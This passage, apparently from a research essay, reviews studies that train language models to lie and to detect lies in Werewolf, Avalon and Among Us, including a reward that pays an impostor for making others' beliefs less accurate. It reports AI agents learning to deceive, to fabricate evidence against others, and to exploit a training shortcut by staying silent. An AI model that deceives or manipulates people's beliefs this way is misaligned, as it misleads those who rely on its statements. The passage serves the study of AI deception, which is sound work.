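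Zhang and colleagues suggest that detection may be easier to teach because the experimenter knows the roles and can give a detector a clear reward for each correct answer. A liar gets its reward only if other players interpret its message as intended and then change their votes, so even a well-made lie may go unrewarded. Rewarding agents only for winning gave a still poorer signal. In Werewolf, the average reward under this training peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38.

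This advantage for detectors depends on someone revealing the truth. Outside games, listeners often never learn whether a message was a lie, while a liar can usually see whether the listener did what the liar wanted. Detection could therefore be harder to learn than lying outside the laboratory, even if it is easier to teach inside one.

Liars also benefit from learning to detect. In Avalon, the Assassin makes the evil side's final guess at who Merlin is. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only winning, the Assassin was the only one of four roles that clearly improved. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable replies throughout the game and concentrated on its final guess.

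When Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to 95% with nine players. These lopsided results suggest that the other side wasn't learning, because in an arms race it would have adapted and brought the win rate back down.

Zhang and colleagues could next put their trained Minions in games with their trained detectors. In the separate experiments, each skill improved only against ordinary models.

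### Training liars and detectors against each other

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Liu, Xia and Sadigh trained both liars and detectors in a simple version of Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote someone out.

Between messages, the software asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for. Crewmates learn to listen by increasing the probability they give to the true impostor. They learn to speak from a reward that depends on how a message changes the others' beliefs:

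reward = total belief in the true impostor after the message − total belief before it.

Suppose three crewmates suspect the true impostor with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. If a crewmate's message raises the total to 1.5, that crewmate receives a reward of 0.6. The impostor's reward has the opposite sign, so it would receive 0.4 for a message that lowered the total from 0.9 to 0.5. This comes close to rewarding deception directly, because the impostor gains by making other agents' beliefs less accurate.

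Each side then trained against earlier versions of the other. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse someone else when accused. This sometimes worked, since crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims. The crewmates also learned to lie, often making up evidence against the real impostor, because they were rewarded for convincing others whether or not their claims were true.

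Sarkar and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that a new opponent could exploit. They measured each generation of crewmates' win rate against an impostor trained specifically to beat it, and tested each generation of impostors against specially trained crewmates in the same way. The crewmates improved greatly in the first round of training. After a few more rounds, their win rate settled between 51% and 56%, and specially trained impostors didn't reduce it much.

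That looks more like an approach to equilibrium than a continuing race. However, the models had only 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the contest may have levelled off because they couldn't learn anything more sophisticated. As in the other Among Us studies, the win rate also includes games that crewmates won by finishing their tasks.

A high win rate during training can be misleading. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent during discussions and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This gave them a nearly perfect record in the first round of training, but it would have failed against an impostor that also stayed silent. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this strategy by always including one crewmate that didn't learn.

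*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar back-and-forth in which one model learns to generate hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and another learns to detect them, with each frozen while the other trains. The generator isn't trying to deceive a listener for its own ends, but the same procedure could train liars and lie detectors, and would leave a series of saved versions of each to compare.

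### Has anyone shown a race?

Liars and detectors have both improved with training, but mostly against opponents that did not change. Only Sarkar and colleagues let both sides of a game adapt, and the crewmates, who act as detectors, remained competitive. It is too early to say which side learns faster, because none of these studies meets the two-sided test of playing every generation of liars against every generation of detectors.

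Sarkar and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to extend, since they have released their code and models. Researchers could save each generation of impostors and crewmates, play all of them against one another, and record who wins and how each message changes the listeners' beliefs. If the latest impostors could still mislead the earliest crewmates, and the latest crewmates could still identify the earliest impostors, both sides would have made lasting progress. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the contest levels off at the same point or continues longer.
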